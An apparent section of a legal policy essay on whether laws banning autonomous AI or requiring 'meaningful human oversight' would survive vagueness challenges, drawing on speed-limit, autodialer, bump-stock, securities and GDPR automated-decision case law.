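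In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court reversed Stanko's conviction by four votes to three. During the argument, a judge asked the state's attorney general what speed a driver could safely assume was legal on a clear day, in a new car, on a dry interstate with light traffic. He answered that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgement. About 190 officers were enforcing the law without specific guidelines on when a speed became illegal.

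The statute listed factors to consider, such as traffic, brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead, but the majority objected that it didn't weight or rank them. To determine a reasonable speed, Stanko would have had to calculate sight and stopping distances, which is normally a job for highway engineers. The court held the speed provision void on its face, meaning for every driver, not only Stanko.

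Two of the dissenting judges thought the case was easy. The road had steep hills and sharp curves, and ranchers used it to take hay to their cattle, so anyone should have known that 85 was too fast. Chief Justice Turnage added that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. The national speed limit had applied for about half of that time, which weakens his argument.

A week later, in *State v. Leuchtman*, prosecutors argued that a driver going more than 100 miles per hour must have known he was breaking the law. The Montana Supreme Court did not need to consider whether the provision was vague in his case, because it had already struck it down for everyone. If a court voids a ban on AI autonomy in this way, the state also loses its cases against developers who plainly had no oversight.

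Montana could still punish dangerous driving under other laws. The day after its first ruling, the Montana Supreme Court decided another appeal by Stanko, whom the police had by some accounts clocked at 117 and 121 miles per hour. The court upheld the state's reckless-driving law, according to *Doing Without Speed Limits* (1999), King and Sunstein's study of Montana as a test of rules and standards. That law is also a standard, but it requires "willful or wanton" disregard for safety, so a careful driver who misjudges the right speed does not commit the offence.

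The attorney general quickly asked for limits of 75 miles per hour on interstates, and 70 by day and 65 by night on two-lane roads, according to Trucknews' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. The legislature adopted numerical limits in 1999 but kept the standard. Under the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, drivers must still go slower than the maximum when that is "reasonable and prudent". A driver can therefore break the law at 50 on an icy road, but where the maximum is 70, drivers know that 71 is too fast even when the road is clear.

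A prosecutor enforcing an AI ban might face questions much like those put to Montana's attorney general. A judge could ask how many agents one engineer may supervise if the agents are reliable and the work is routine. "It depends" would be a truthful answer, and listing factors without weights would add little. However, *Stanko* was decided by a single vote in one state's court, under that state's constitution. Drivers were also used to numerical speed limits, so it was easy to see what the legislature had left out. Meaningful oversight has no accepted number, and a court may be more forgiving when the legislature had no obvious figure to choose.

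### Imagined crimes and real conduct

Three more recent US Supreme Court decisions suggest that whether a standard gives fair notice depends partly on what a judge has to apply it to. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the defendant had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. A violent felony included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the courts had to decide whether that counted as a violent felony.

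Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges had to answer by imagining the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimating how risky it was, rather than by looking at what Johnson had done with the shotgun. Justice Scalia, who had defended firm rules in his 1989 lecture, wrote that this left judges uncertain how to picture the ordinary case. For example, they had to decide whether someone who tampers with a witness ordinarily offers a bribe or threatens violence. He wrote that it was also uncertain how much risk counted as serious. The Court had tried and failed several times to settle the meaning of the clause, so it held the clause void.

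Scalia did not doubt that a legislature may use a phrase such as "substantial risk" if courts apply it to what a person did on a particular occasion. Dozens of federal and state laws use such phrases. But he rejected the idea that a vague law is valid as long as some conduct clearly falls within it, and that rejection makes it easier for a defendant to challenge a whole clause.

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended *Johnson* to a similar definition in immigration law. Although deportation is a civil matter, the Court used the strict test because deportation is so severe. *United States v. Davis* (2019) concerned a longer sentence for using a gun in a violent crime. The government tried to save another such definition by asking the Court to read it as referring to the defendant's actual conduct. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, accepted that this reading would avoid the vagueness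 problem, but he held that the text did not allow it and that Congress would have to write any new law.

### What a system did and what it might do

An offence of running an AI system with "no meaningful human oversight" would concern conduct that a court could investigate. The court could examine the agent's logs, find out who was watching and ask whether that person could have intervened. If an agent emptied thousands of bank accounts overnight while everyone was asleep, a jury would have little trouble applying the phrase. Harder cases would require a judgement of degree, but the Supreme Court has long accepted such judgements in criminal law. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), it held that competition law was not too vague merely because defendants had to estimate which restraints of trade a jury would find unreasonable, although it reversed the convictions because of faulty jury instructions.

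The defence could reply that *Stanko* also concerned real conduct. It could add that judges trusted people to know what disturbs a school because everyone has been to one, whereas few jurors have supervised an AI agent.

The defence can also draw an argument from *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a Ninth Circuit ruling from March 2026. The case concerned a California law on children's online privacy that barred businesses from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being, and allowed some other uses only if they were in "the best interests of children". The federal appeals court found both phrases likely to be too vague and kept those provisions blocked. The state pointed to clear examples, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser, but the judges were more concerned with cases of lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the law gave no guidance.

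California also argued that family courts use the "best interests" test every day. The Ninth Circuit answered that a family judge studies one child's circumstances with a full record, whereas a business would have to decide in advance what was good for every child who might use its service. An AI developer that sells agents to ten thousand customers would have a similar problem, because it would need to choose one form of oversight for all of them before knowing how they would use the agents. A hospital that runs a single agent on its own records would be closer to the family court. A legislature could reduce the risk by applying the phrase to whoever runs a particular agent and giving developers more specific duties.

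The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" would probably survive in a law that punishes a harmful act. It would be more vulnerable in a law that makes the lack of oversight itself a crime, because a jury could then convict someone whose weekly reviews had never led to harm.

The phrase "can easily be modified", from the sponsors' summary of the Sanders and Casar bill, is harder to defend. It covers systems that lack the forbidden abilities but could acquire them. A court would have to imagine the modification, including who makes it, how much computing power they have and how long they spend on it. It would then have to decide whether the modification was easy and whether the modified system outperformed people across enough domains. This resembles the double uncertainty in *Johnson*, where judges had to imagine a crime and then decide whether its risk was serious enough.

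Prosecutors could reasonably reply that the judges in *Johnson* had to ignore the facts, whereas here the court would have a real system in front of it, and experts could try to modify it. Federal firearms law already uses a similar test, treating a gun as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), an appeals court applied this test to a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a machine shop.

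The comparison with guns fails when methods improve after a system's release. A gunsmith knows which parts an old rifle needs. But suppose a company releases a harmless model in January, and in June a student publishes a way to make it dangerous by retraining it with little compute. The model could "easily be modified" in June, and arguably it could have been in January too, if someone had known how. The company had no way to find this out in January. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by specifying the modification, for example as one that takes less than 10^22 further operations using methods that were public when the company released the model. The rule would then depend on a number again and have the weaknesses of any compute threshold.

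A ban on systems that "could" devise and carry out a plan to strip humanity of power would be even harder to apply, because no expert could safely test for that ability. *Davis* suggests that if Congress writes a test of what a system could do, a court may enforce it or strike it down, but is unlikely to save it by requiring proof that the system had tried.

### What knowledge and intent can fix

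Lawmakers can protect developers who misunderstand their system in good faith by requiring scienter, which means proof of a guilty state of mind. Under Montana's reckless-driving law, a driver was guilty only if they disregarded other people's safety. A similar AI offence could require that a company knew nobody was able to stop its agent. The prosecution would then need messages, warnings or test results to show what the company knew.

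Scienter helps much less if what the defendant must know is itself vague. California argued in *Netchoice* that its law was fair because a business broke it only if it knew, or had reason to know, that its conduct was materially detrimental. The court rejected this argument because businesses could not tell what "materially detrimental" meant. It distinguished an older case about a ban on selling pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy, when the seller had reasonable cause to believe that the buyer would make illegal drugs. A shopkeeper in that position may be unsure what a customer plans, but knows what making illegal drugs is.

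By the same reasoning, a developer can know as a fact "that no person could halt the system within an hour", whereas "knowing that oversight was not meaningful" is mainly a matter of opinion about the law. Requiring proof of the latter would still protect a developer who sincerely thought a weekly review was enough, but that developer could not learn from the requirement how often to review the logs.

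A legislature could also make it a crime to disobey a specific order. An inspector applying the open standard might tell a company in writing that its 400 agents need a supervisor who can stop them all within five minutes, and give it two days to comply. The company could appeal, but anyone who ignored the order could hardly claim they had no notice. This also fits the reasoning in *Hoffman Estates*, under which a law can be vaguer where a business can ask officials what it means. However, the first violation would go unpunished, which is a serious drawback if it might cause irreversible harm.

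### Challenges to state AI laws

Courts have only begun to consider vagueness challenges to AI laws, and most of the arguments come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI first challenged a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, according to the ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). In January 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing in part that it was too vague, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported.

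On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law immediately. xAI had complained that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal answered that the company used "dataset" "with ease" throughout its own complaint (JD Supra, *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*). The decision is preliminary. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but to stop the law immediately the company had to show that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). The case has since gone to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting transparency in July (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

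A prosecutor could use Bernal's answer, since AI companies often write about human oversight in their own safety documents. But a company can use a word without knowing exactly what it covers. Companies that use "meaningful" also don't have to agree on what it means, because it expresses a judgement of quality, whereas "dataset" is a technical noun whose scope engineers mostly agree on.

xAI made a longer argument against Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Penalties were up to $20,000 per violation. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, the company objected to a string of open terms. The Act covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about such things as jobs and loans, and xAI asked when a system became one. It also asked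 how general a "general statement" about a system's uses had to be, and whether one consumer's complaint was a "credible report" of discrimination.

The Act does not define "reasonable care," as xAI pointed out, but courts have applied the phrase in accident cases for well over a century. The company also objected that the definition of "substantial factor" included "any use" of AI to produce content on which someone bases a decision. This is mainly a complaint about breadth, and a broad law can still be clear. A stronger objection was that Colorado's attorney general would both write the detailed rules and have exclusive power to enforce them. This resembles the position of the officer in *Kolender*, who decided what was credible, although an attorney general who publishes rules beforehand gives companies more warning than an officer on the street.

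No court decided whether xAI was right. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of the company, the US Justice Department and Colorado, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. The new law still contains an open term. It applies where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The privacy group EPIC notes that the attorney general must make rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

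In July, xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech arguments in that case. *Netchoice* is probably still the most useful ruling for drafters, even though it was not about AI, because the judges examined general words of the kind that a ban on autonomy might use. They found those words too vague even though the penalties were civil and at most $7,500 per child. However, the judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction, and they noted that courts apply the vagueness doctrine more rigorously when a law affects speech.

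### Life imprisonment and Article 7

British courts could not strike down the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill for vagueness once Parliament had passed it. A developer who thought it too vague would rely instead on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to mean that the law must define offences clearly. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it held that people must be able to tell from the wording, with the help of court decisions if necessary, which acts would make them criminally liable.

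The fair notice requirement still allows many open standards, especially in business. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling medicines without being a pharmacist, because he sold products such as vitamin C. He argued that the definition of a medicine was too unclear. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, partly because people who run a business can take legal advice and should take special care over the risks of what they do. An AI company with a large legal department would have little chance of succeeding with the same argument.

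English courts have accepted an open standard for an offence that carries life imprisonment. In *R v Misra and Srivastava* (2004), two doctors failed to recognise and treat a patient's severe infection after a knee operation, and he died. A jury convicted them of manslaughter by gross negligence. They argued that the offence was circular, because jurors had to convict if they thought the negligence was bad enough to be a crime. The Court of Appeal rejected this, reasoning that the law was certain and that jurors were deciding a question of fact, whether the negligence was gross. It also thought that Article 7 required no more certainty than English common law already did.

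The House of Lords was stricter with public nuisance, an old common-law offence, in *R v Rimmington* and *R v Goldstein* (2005). Anthony Rimmington was charged with it for posting 538 racist packages to different people. Harry Goldstein had put salt in an envelope to a friend as a joke, and it leaked at a sorting office and caused an anthrax scare. Lord Bingham wrote that nobody should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough for them to know what it forbids before they act. The judges kept the offence but ruled for both men. They held that public nuisance requires harm to the public as a group, which separate letters to individuals did not cause, and that Goldstein could not reasonably have known the salt would escape.

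A court trying a developer under clause 7 of the UK bill would be more likely to read the offence narrowly than to reject it, because the Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to interpret legislation in line with the Convention as far as they can. They might hold that human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" only when the person made no real decision, and give the developer the benefit of the doubt in cases between no real decision and full control. An American court can also narrow a statute, but as *Davis* shows, it may strike the law down when the text does not allow a narrower reading.

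*Misra* supports the bill less than it first appears to. In that case a patient had died, and other doctors could testify about how a competent doctor would have treated them. The bill would allow a conviction before any harm, for work on a system that could exercise a skill without "meaningful human direction or control". Expert witnesses could not describe normal practice if the industry had not settled on one. They would also be testifying about what the system might do, rather than about treatment a patient had already received.

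Requiring proof of the developer's mental state partly makes up for the vagueness of an open standard. Intentional development is fairly easy to recognise if a company has told its investors that it is building superintelligence. Recklessness is less clear, because it depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, and people in the field disagree about which projects are dangerous. If ministers publish detailed precautions and test thresholds, developers could consult them before acting, which would strengthen the government's case under Article 7.

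If a court found no acceptable way to read the offence, it could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention under section 4 of the Human Rights Act. The declaration would not affect the law's validity or bind the parties. A developer serving a life sentence could convince the court that the offence was too uncertain and still remain in prison until Parliament changed the law or a further challenge succeeded, possibly at the European Court in Strasbourg.

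## How courts have read "automatic" and "human intervention"

If a ban on AI autonomy survives a constitutional challenge, courts will still have to decide how much human involvement exempts a system. They have faced a similar question with telephone dialling machines, rifles, pyramid schemes and software that blocks taxi drivers' accounts. In some of these cases, a mouse click or a steady push on a rifle was enough human involvement. In others, the courts disregarded human work because someone or something else made the important decisions.

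### A click for every call

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts using an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call mobile phones without the recipient's consent. People can claim $500 to $1,500 for each illegal call or text, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. The definition doesn't mention human involvement.

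The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which implements the Act, introduced that idea in 2003. Many telemarketers had switched from dialling random numbers to using "predictive dialers", which call people from a stored list and estimate when a salesperson will be free to talk. To cover these machines, the FCC described an autodialer's basic function as dialling "without human intervention". It never made clear whether this was a requirement. Gordon Rees' *D.C. Circuit Issues Awaited Decision* explains that in 2015 the FCC repeated the phrase but declined to exempt machines that could not dial without a person. Meanwhile, the number of people suing under the Act grew from 14 in 2008 to 4,638 in 2016, according to Fox Rothschild's *At what point do we simply say* (2020).

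Some debt collectors responded by having people click to launch each call. *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery Collection Agency, Inc.* (2016), a ruling by a federal trial court in Florida, describes one such system, Human Call Initiator, made by the software company LiveVox. A "clicker agent" sees a telephone number on the screen and clicks to launch the call. If someone answers, the clicker passes the call to a "closer agent", who speaks to them. Eduardo Pozo, who said he had received more than 40 calls about somebody else's debt, sued the collector. The court held that the system was not an autodialer, because it could not dial until a person clicked. Other courts had held that different LiveVox systems, in which the software dialled through a list by itself, were autodialers.

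The click did not have to involve a choice. In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018), a loan agency had used the same system to call Maurice Collins 206 times in nine months. Collins argued that the human intervention was not "meaningful", because the clicker worked through the list in order and had no button to skip a number. The federal trial court in New Jersey accepted that the clicker's role "may seem minimal", but ruled for the agency and noted that every court to examine the issue had ruled the same way. The click was almost purely nominal approval, since the clicker knew nothing about the debtor and could not turn down a call, but it was enough for the system to count as manual in law.

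These rulings were consistent enough that companies bought equipment to fit them. Hilton Grand Vacations (2021) told the US Supreme Court that it had chosen a more expensive and less efficient system, in which an employee had to press a button for each call. It won on appeal, although the equipment "dials the numbers itself" after the click, as Manatt's *Circuit Split Continues* reports. The button limited the number of calls, but nobody had to consider whether a particular call was justified. Someone who clicks every three seconds can launch 9,600 calls in an eight-hour shift, so 100,000 calls a day would take eleven people.

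Courts were stricter when one click set off many messages. In *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), a business used web programs to text advertisements to a stored list of customers. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that clicking "send" on a whole campaign was not enough human intervention, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Now that's a circuit split* (2020). The law firm Severson & Werson reports that the judges acknowledged the line was hard to draw, since every system needs a person at some point. The judges wanted someone to enter the numbers for an individual call or text, which LexBlog contrasts with merely starting a process.

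The Ninth Circuit had similarly decided in 2018 that a machine could be an autodialer even if a person had to switch it on or trigger it. A trial court applying that decision still exempted the clicker system because a person had to initiate each call, according to the National Law Review's *LiveVox HCI Not an ATDS Under Marks v. Crunch*. By 2020, a fairly workable line had therefore emerged between manual systems, where a person acted once for each call, and automatic ones, where a person acted once for a whole batch.

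### How much automation is too much

The word "capacity" caused a separate dispute. In 2015 the FCC decided that a machine's capacity included what it could do if its software were changed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned this in *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (2018). Anyone can add dialling software to a smartphone, so the court objected that the FCC's reading would make nearly every American "a TCPA-violator-in-waiting". The court also criticised the FCC's conflicting statements on human intervention but, as Reed Smith's *Autodialers, reassigned numbers and revocation* (2018) points out, did not replace them with a clear test.

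The judge in *Pozo* had already rejected a similar argument. He accepted that the debt collector could hire programmers to rewrite the software and remove the clickers, but he did not think this gave the existing system the capacity to dial automatically. The words "can easily be modified" in the Sanders and Casar definition would make it harder for a defendant to rely on this reasoning. A court could still interpret "easily" narrowly if a broad reading would cover software that millions of people use.

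The Supreme Court considered the definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, kept receiving texts about attempts to log in to one. According to the law firm King & Spalding, federal appeals courts had split three to three on whether the Act covers only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. The Supreme Court adopted this narrower reading, partly because the broader one would cover almost every modern mobile phone.

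Duguid had proposed using the degree of human involvement to exempt ordinary phones. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, answered that all devices need some human intervention, even if someone only programs a phone to reply automatically to texts that arrive in "do not disturb" mode. The Court declined to take on "such a difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much" (quoted in Nixon Peabody, 2021).

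Eighteen years after the FCC introduced the phrase "human intervention", the Court made it irrelevant to most cases without deciding what it meant. New federal cases under the Act fell from 975 in the six months before the decision to 674 in the six months after, according to the Institute for Legal Reform (2021), a business lobby group. But lawyers still argue about whether click systems are autodialers. In January 2026 a federal court in California again held that a LiveVox click system was not one, as TCPAWorld's *NICE WIN!* (2026) reports, although the plaintiff had neither a lawyer nor an expert witness.

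### Bump stocks

A 1934 federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder, and it lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. After each shot, the recoil throws the gun back, which releases the trigger, and the push brings the trigger forward against the finger again.

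The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman using them killed 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas. The ATF reversed its position the next year and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks or face prosecution. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued. He lost in the trial court and in his first appeal, then won on rehearing (Welty, *Supreme Court*).

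In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cargill. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion relied on how the trigger works. After each shot, the trigger of a semiautomatic rifle has to move forward and reset before it can fire again. A bump stock speeds up this cycle but does not remove it, so the majority concluded that each shot is a separate "function of the trigger".

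Thomas added that the gun would not fire "automatically" even if the whole burst counted as one function of the trigger. The shooter also has to keep pushing forward with the right amount of pressure, so firing takes a single function "and then some". He compared the rifle with the Ithaca Model 37, an old shotgun that can fire repeatedly while the trigger is held down, but only if the user works the pump for each shot. The ATF accepted that the shotgun was not automatic.

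Sotomayor, dissenting, focused on what the shooter does rather than what the trigger does. With a bump stock, the shooter starts the burst with one action and then keeps up steady pressure, much as a soldier holds down the trigger of an M16 assault rifle. She argued that "automatically" cannot mean without any human input, since even an M16 needs some. In her view, Congress restricted machine guns because they let people fire continuously without pulling the trigger repeatedly, and bump stocks do the same. A professional can fire about 180 rounds a minute from an ordinary semiautomatic rifle, compared with 400 to 800 with a bump stock and 700 to 950 from an M16.

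She also warned that the majority's reading would make the law easy to evade. Thomas replied that a law covering every traditional machine gun is not useless, and that Congress could have defined a machine gun by its rate of fire. A limit of 300 rounds a minute would have distinguished bump-stock fire from the fastest unaided shooting. But people can bump-fire an ordinary rifle by hooking a finger through a belt loop, so a limit on how fast a gun can fire might have covered millions of semiautomatic rifles. The FCC had run into the same problem with smartphones.

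Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority but thought that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He considered the text clear and left any change to Congress. The ruling made bump stocks legal again under federal law. A lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal said it probably did not endanger most of the bans in about 15 states and Washington, DC.

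Courts applying the two opinions would treat some AI approvals differently. Suppose an engineer holds down the Enter key while a program displays one approval box after another. A court that counted approvals as Thomas counted movements of the trigger would find hundreds of separate human acts. A court that followed Sotomayor would find one human act, holding down the key, and would treat the approvals that followed as automatic.

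### Investors who did a little work

Courts were less literal about a similar word, "solely", in American investment law. Companies that sell securities must generally register them and disclose information to buyers. The statutory definition of a security includes an "investment contract", a term Congress did not define. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly with contracts under which it tended the trees and shared out the profits. The Supreme Court held that these were investment contracts because people put money into a common enterprise and expected profits "solely from the efforts of others".

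If courts read "solely" literally, a promoter could escape the law by giving every investor a small job. Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Glenn W. Turner Enterprises, Inc* describes how Glenn Turner's company, Dare To Be Great, sold self-improvement plans that also gave buyers a chance to earn money by selling plans to others. The buyers had to find recruits and bring them to meetings, where the company's people made most of the sales pitch. The company argued that its buyers earned their profits partly through their own work.

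The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Glenn W. Turner Enterprises, Inc* (1973). It reasoned that a promoter could too easily evade a strict test by requiring "a modicum of effort" from the buyer. It asked instead whether the efforts of people other than the buyer were the "undeniably significant ones", meaning the essential management that the success of the business depended on. The Fifth Circuit took the same approach a year later in *SEC v. Koscot Interplanetary, Inc* (1974), a case about another Turner company, which sold cosmetics. The Supreme Court noted the *Turner* reading in 1975 but expressed no view on it.

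The Fifth Circuit later applied the idea to investors who had full control on paper. In *Williamson v. Tucker* (1981), it held that partners with real management powers normally do not hold securities, but it allowed exceptions where the agreement gave partners too little power, they knew too little about the business to use their power intelligently, or they had no realistic way to replace the manager. All three could apply to someone supervising AI agents. A hospital administrator may have the legal right to overrule an agent but not understand its recommendations, or may have no other way to get the work done.

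### Reviewers whose work nobody could see

European courts have examined human review most directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each decision.

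Uber tried a version of this defence against drivers who wanted an explanation of the software's role in closing their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had been involved, so it did not treat the closures as fully automated. The same court did find an automated decision in a parallel case against Ola, a rival company. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe that judgment as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to an explanation of such a decision.

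The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more sceptical on 4 April 2023. Uber said that a risk team in Krakow manually investigated every case that its software flagged as possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023). It also noted a lack of examples or figures about drivers who had received a warning and a temporary block. Such figures would be good evidence in a dispute over an AI agent, because reviewers who never overrule the software may not be reviewing its decisions at all.

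According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. Three of the four drivers in the case established that Uber had wrongly refused them information. WageIndicator records that the drivers in the Ola appeal also asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys, and that the court treated such processes as automated decisions. A court ruled against Uber again in October 2023 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

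The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 that December, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the agency would owe the customer no explanation and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. They left the German court to determine how heavily the lender had relied on it.

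In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. A telephone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. It also held that a business claiming trade secrets must show them to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests. This makes it harder for a company to assert human involvement without evidence.

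### Why some courts read literally

| Law | What the person did | Did it take the case outside the law? | How long the issue stayed unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autodialers, clicker systems | Clicked once for each call | Yes | From 2003 to 2021, when the Supreme Court decided the definition on other grounds |
| Autodialers, *Duran* | Clicked once for a batch of texts | No | As above |
| Machine guns, *Cargill* | Kept pushing the gun forward | Yes | From the ATF's 2018 rule to 2024 |
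| Investment contracts, *Turner* | Brought recruits to sales meetings | No | From 1946 to 1973, and the Supreme Court has still not ruled |
| Automated decisions, Uber | Reviewed fraud signals, with little proof of substance | No | From the GDPR's start in 2018 to 2023 |

Criminal penalties only partly explain this pattern. Courts traditionally resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the appeals court that ruled for Cargill relied partly on this principle. But Thomas did not need it, because he thought the text was clear. *Duguid* was also a literal ruling, although the penalties at issue were civil. Courts have kept the flexible reading of "solely" in securities law, even though deliberate violations can lead to prison.

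The wording of the law better explains how the courts ruled. Congress defined machine guns and autodialers by a mechanism, so the Supreme Court examined the mechanism. Congress left "investment contract" undefined, and "solely" came from the Supreme Court's own test, so judges could relax it more freely than a word in a statute. Sotomayor's opinions also suggest that the text matters more than a judge's general outlook. Her dissent in *Cargill* relied partly on the law's purpose, but SCOTUSblog called her opinion in *Duguid* "strikingly textualist".

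The GDPR does not fit this explanation neatly, because its text includes "solely" and European courts still discounted symbolic review. EU judges routinely interpret legislation in light of its aims, which the GDPR states in a long preamble. A purposive reading may also have been easier because Uber had to give drivers information, whereas an owner who kept a bump stock could have gone to prison. Comparing four bodies of law from different courts and decades is not enough to separate these causes properly.

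The courts also differed over who had to produce the evidence. Collins lost partly because he could not show that the dialling system was capable of working without clickers, whereas Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had done. If a regulator had to prove that an AI company's reviewers were inattentive, it could easily lack the evidence it needed, as Collins did.

### What this predicts for a ban on autonomy

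A ban that refers only to human approval would probably let nominal approval count, at least in an American court. In the example of the company whose engineer approves 1,200 proposals from 400 agents in an hour, at three seconds each, the agents would not be acting automatically under the reasoning in the clicker cases, because a person authorised each proposal before it went ahead. The company could win even if the engineer had no button to reject a proposal. But it would lose under *Duran* if the engineer had clicked once to start all 400 agents and then gone home.

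A court could read clause 6(3) of the UK bill this way, but the words "nominal or perfunctory" in clause 5(4) would give it a textual reason to examine the approval itself. Collins asked for a "meaningful" test that was not in the statute, whereas a plaintiff relying on California's SB 53 could point to that word in the text.

Once a court examines the quality of human review, the Uber and *Williamson* rulings suggest that the company would need records of what the reviewers saw, how often they rejected proposals, and whether they had the authority and expertise to do so. An engineer who had rejected 90 of the 1,200 proposals for stated reasons would be a much better witness than one who had rejected none, although a careful reviewer might find little to reject if the agent were very reliable.

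Courts would probably take years to settle these points. The shortest of the four disputes lasted almost five years and the autodialer dispute lasted eighteen, while the systems companies use for AI research can change within months. A legislature could save some of that time by addressing the hardest cases in the statute. For example, it could provide that an approval does not count if the reviewer had no means of refusing, or if one action approved a batch of unrelated decisions. These two rules would have changed the result for the clickers in *Collins* and made the rule in *Duran* explicit, without a judge having to decide how much automation is too much.

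## How regulators have filled in open definitions of automation

Regulators can publish a definition without waiting for a lawsuit, so they should be able to clarify a phrase like "meaningful human oversight" sooner than courts can. The FCC's handling of autodialers shows that they may not, but other regulators have tried harder to define similar phrases in laws on trading, hiring, privacy and AI. Most of them made the phrases clearer, although some of the clearer definitions depend on facts that only the regulated company knows.

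### Algorithmic trading in Europe

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, puts extra duties on firms whose computers set the details of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The law doesn't define "limited". These firms must notify their national regulator and keep controls on their systems.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) clarified that human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A trader who picks the share but lets software choose when to buy is therefore trading algorithmically.

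The law has a stricter category for high-frequency trading, which combines very fast connections to an exchange, no human intervention in individual orders, and a high rate of messages (orders, quotes and cancellations). The Commission defined a high rate as an average of at least 2 messages a second for any single financial instrument on an exchange or other trading venue, or at least 4 a second for all instruments on that venue. The count includes only messages about widely traded instruments, mainly those a firm sends when trading with its own money.

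Two messages a second comes to 61,200 over a trading day of eight and a half hours. But an average can hide bursts. A firm that sent 50,000 messages in one minute every day, and none at any other time, would average about 1.6 a second and stay below both limits. The count is easy to check, though, because trading venues must give firms monthly estimates on request, based on the previous 12 months.

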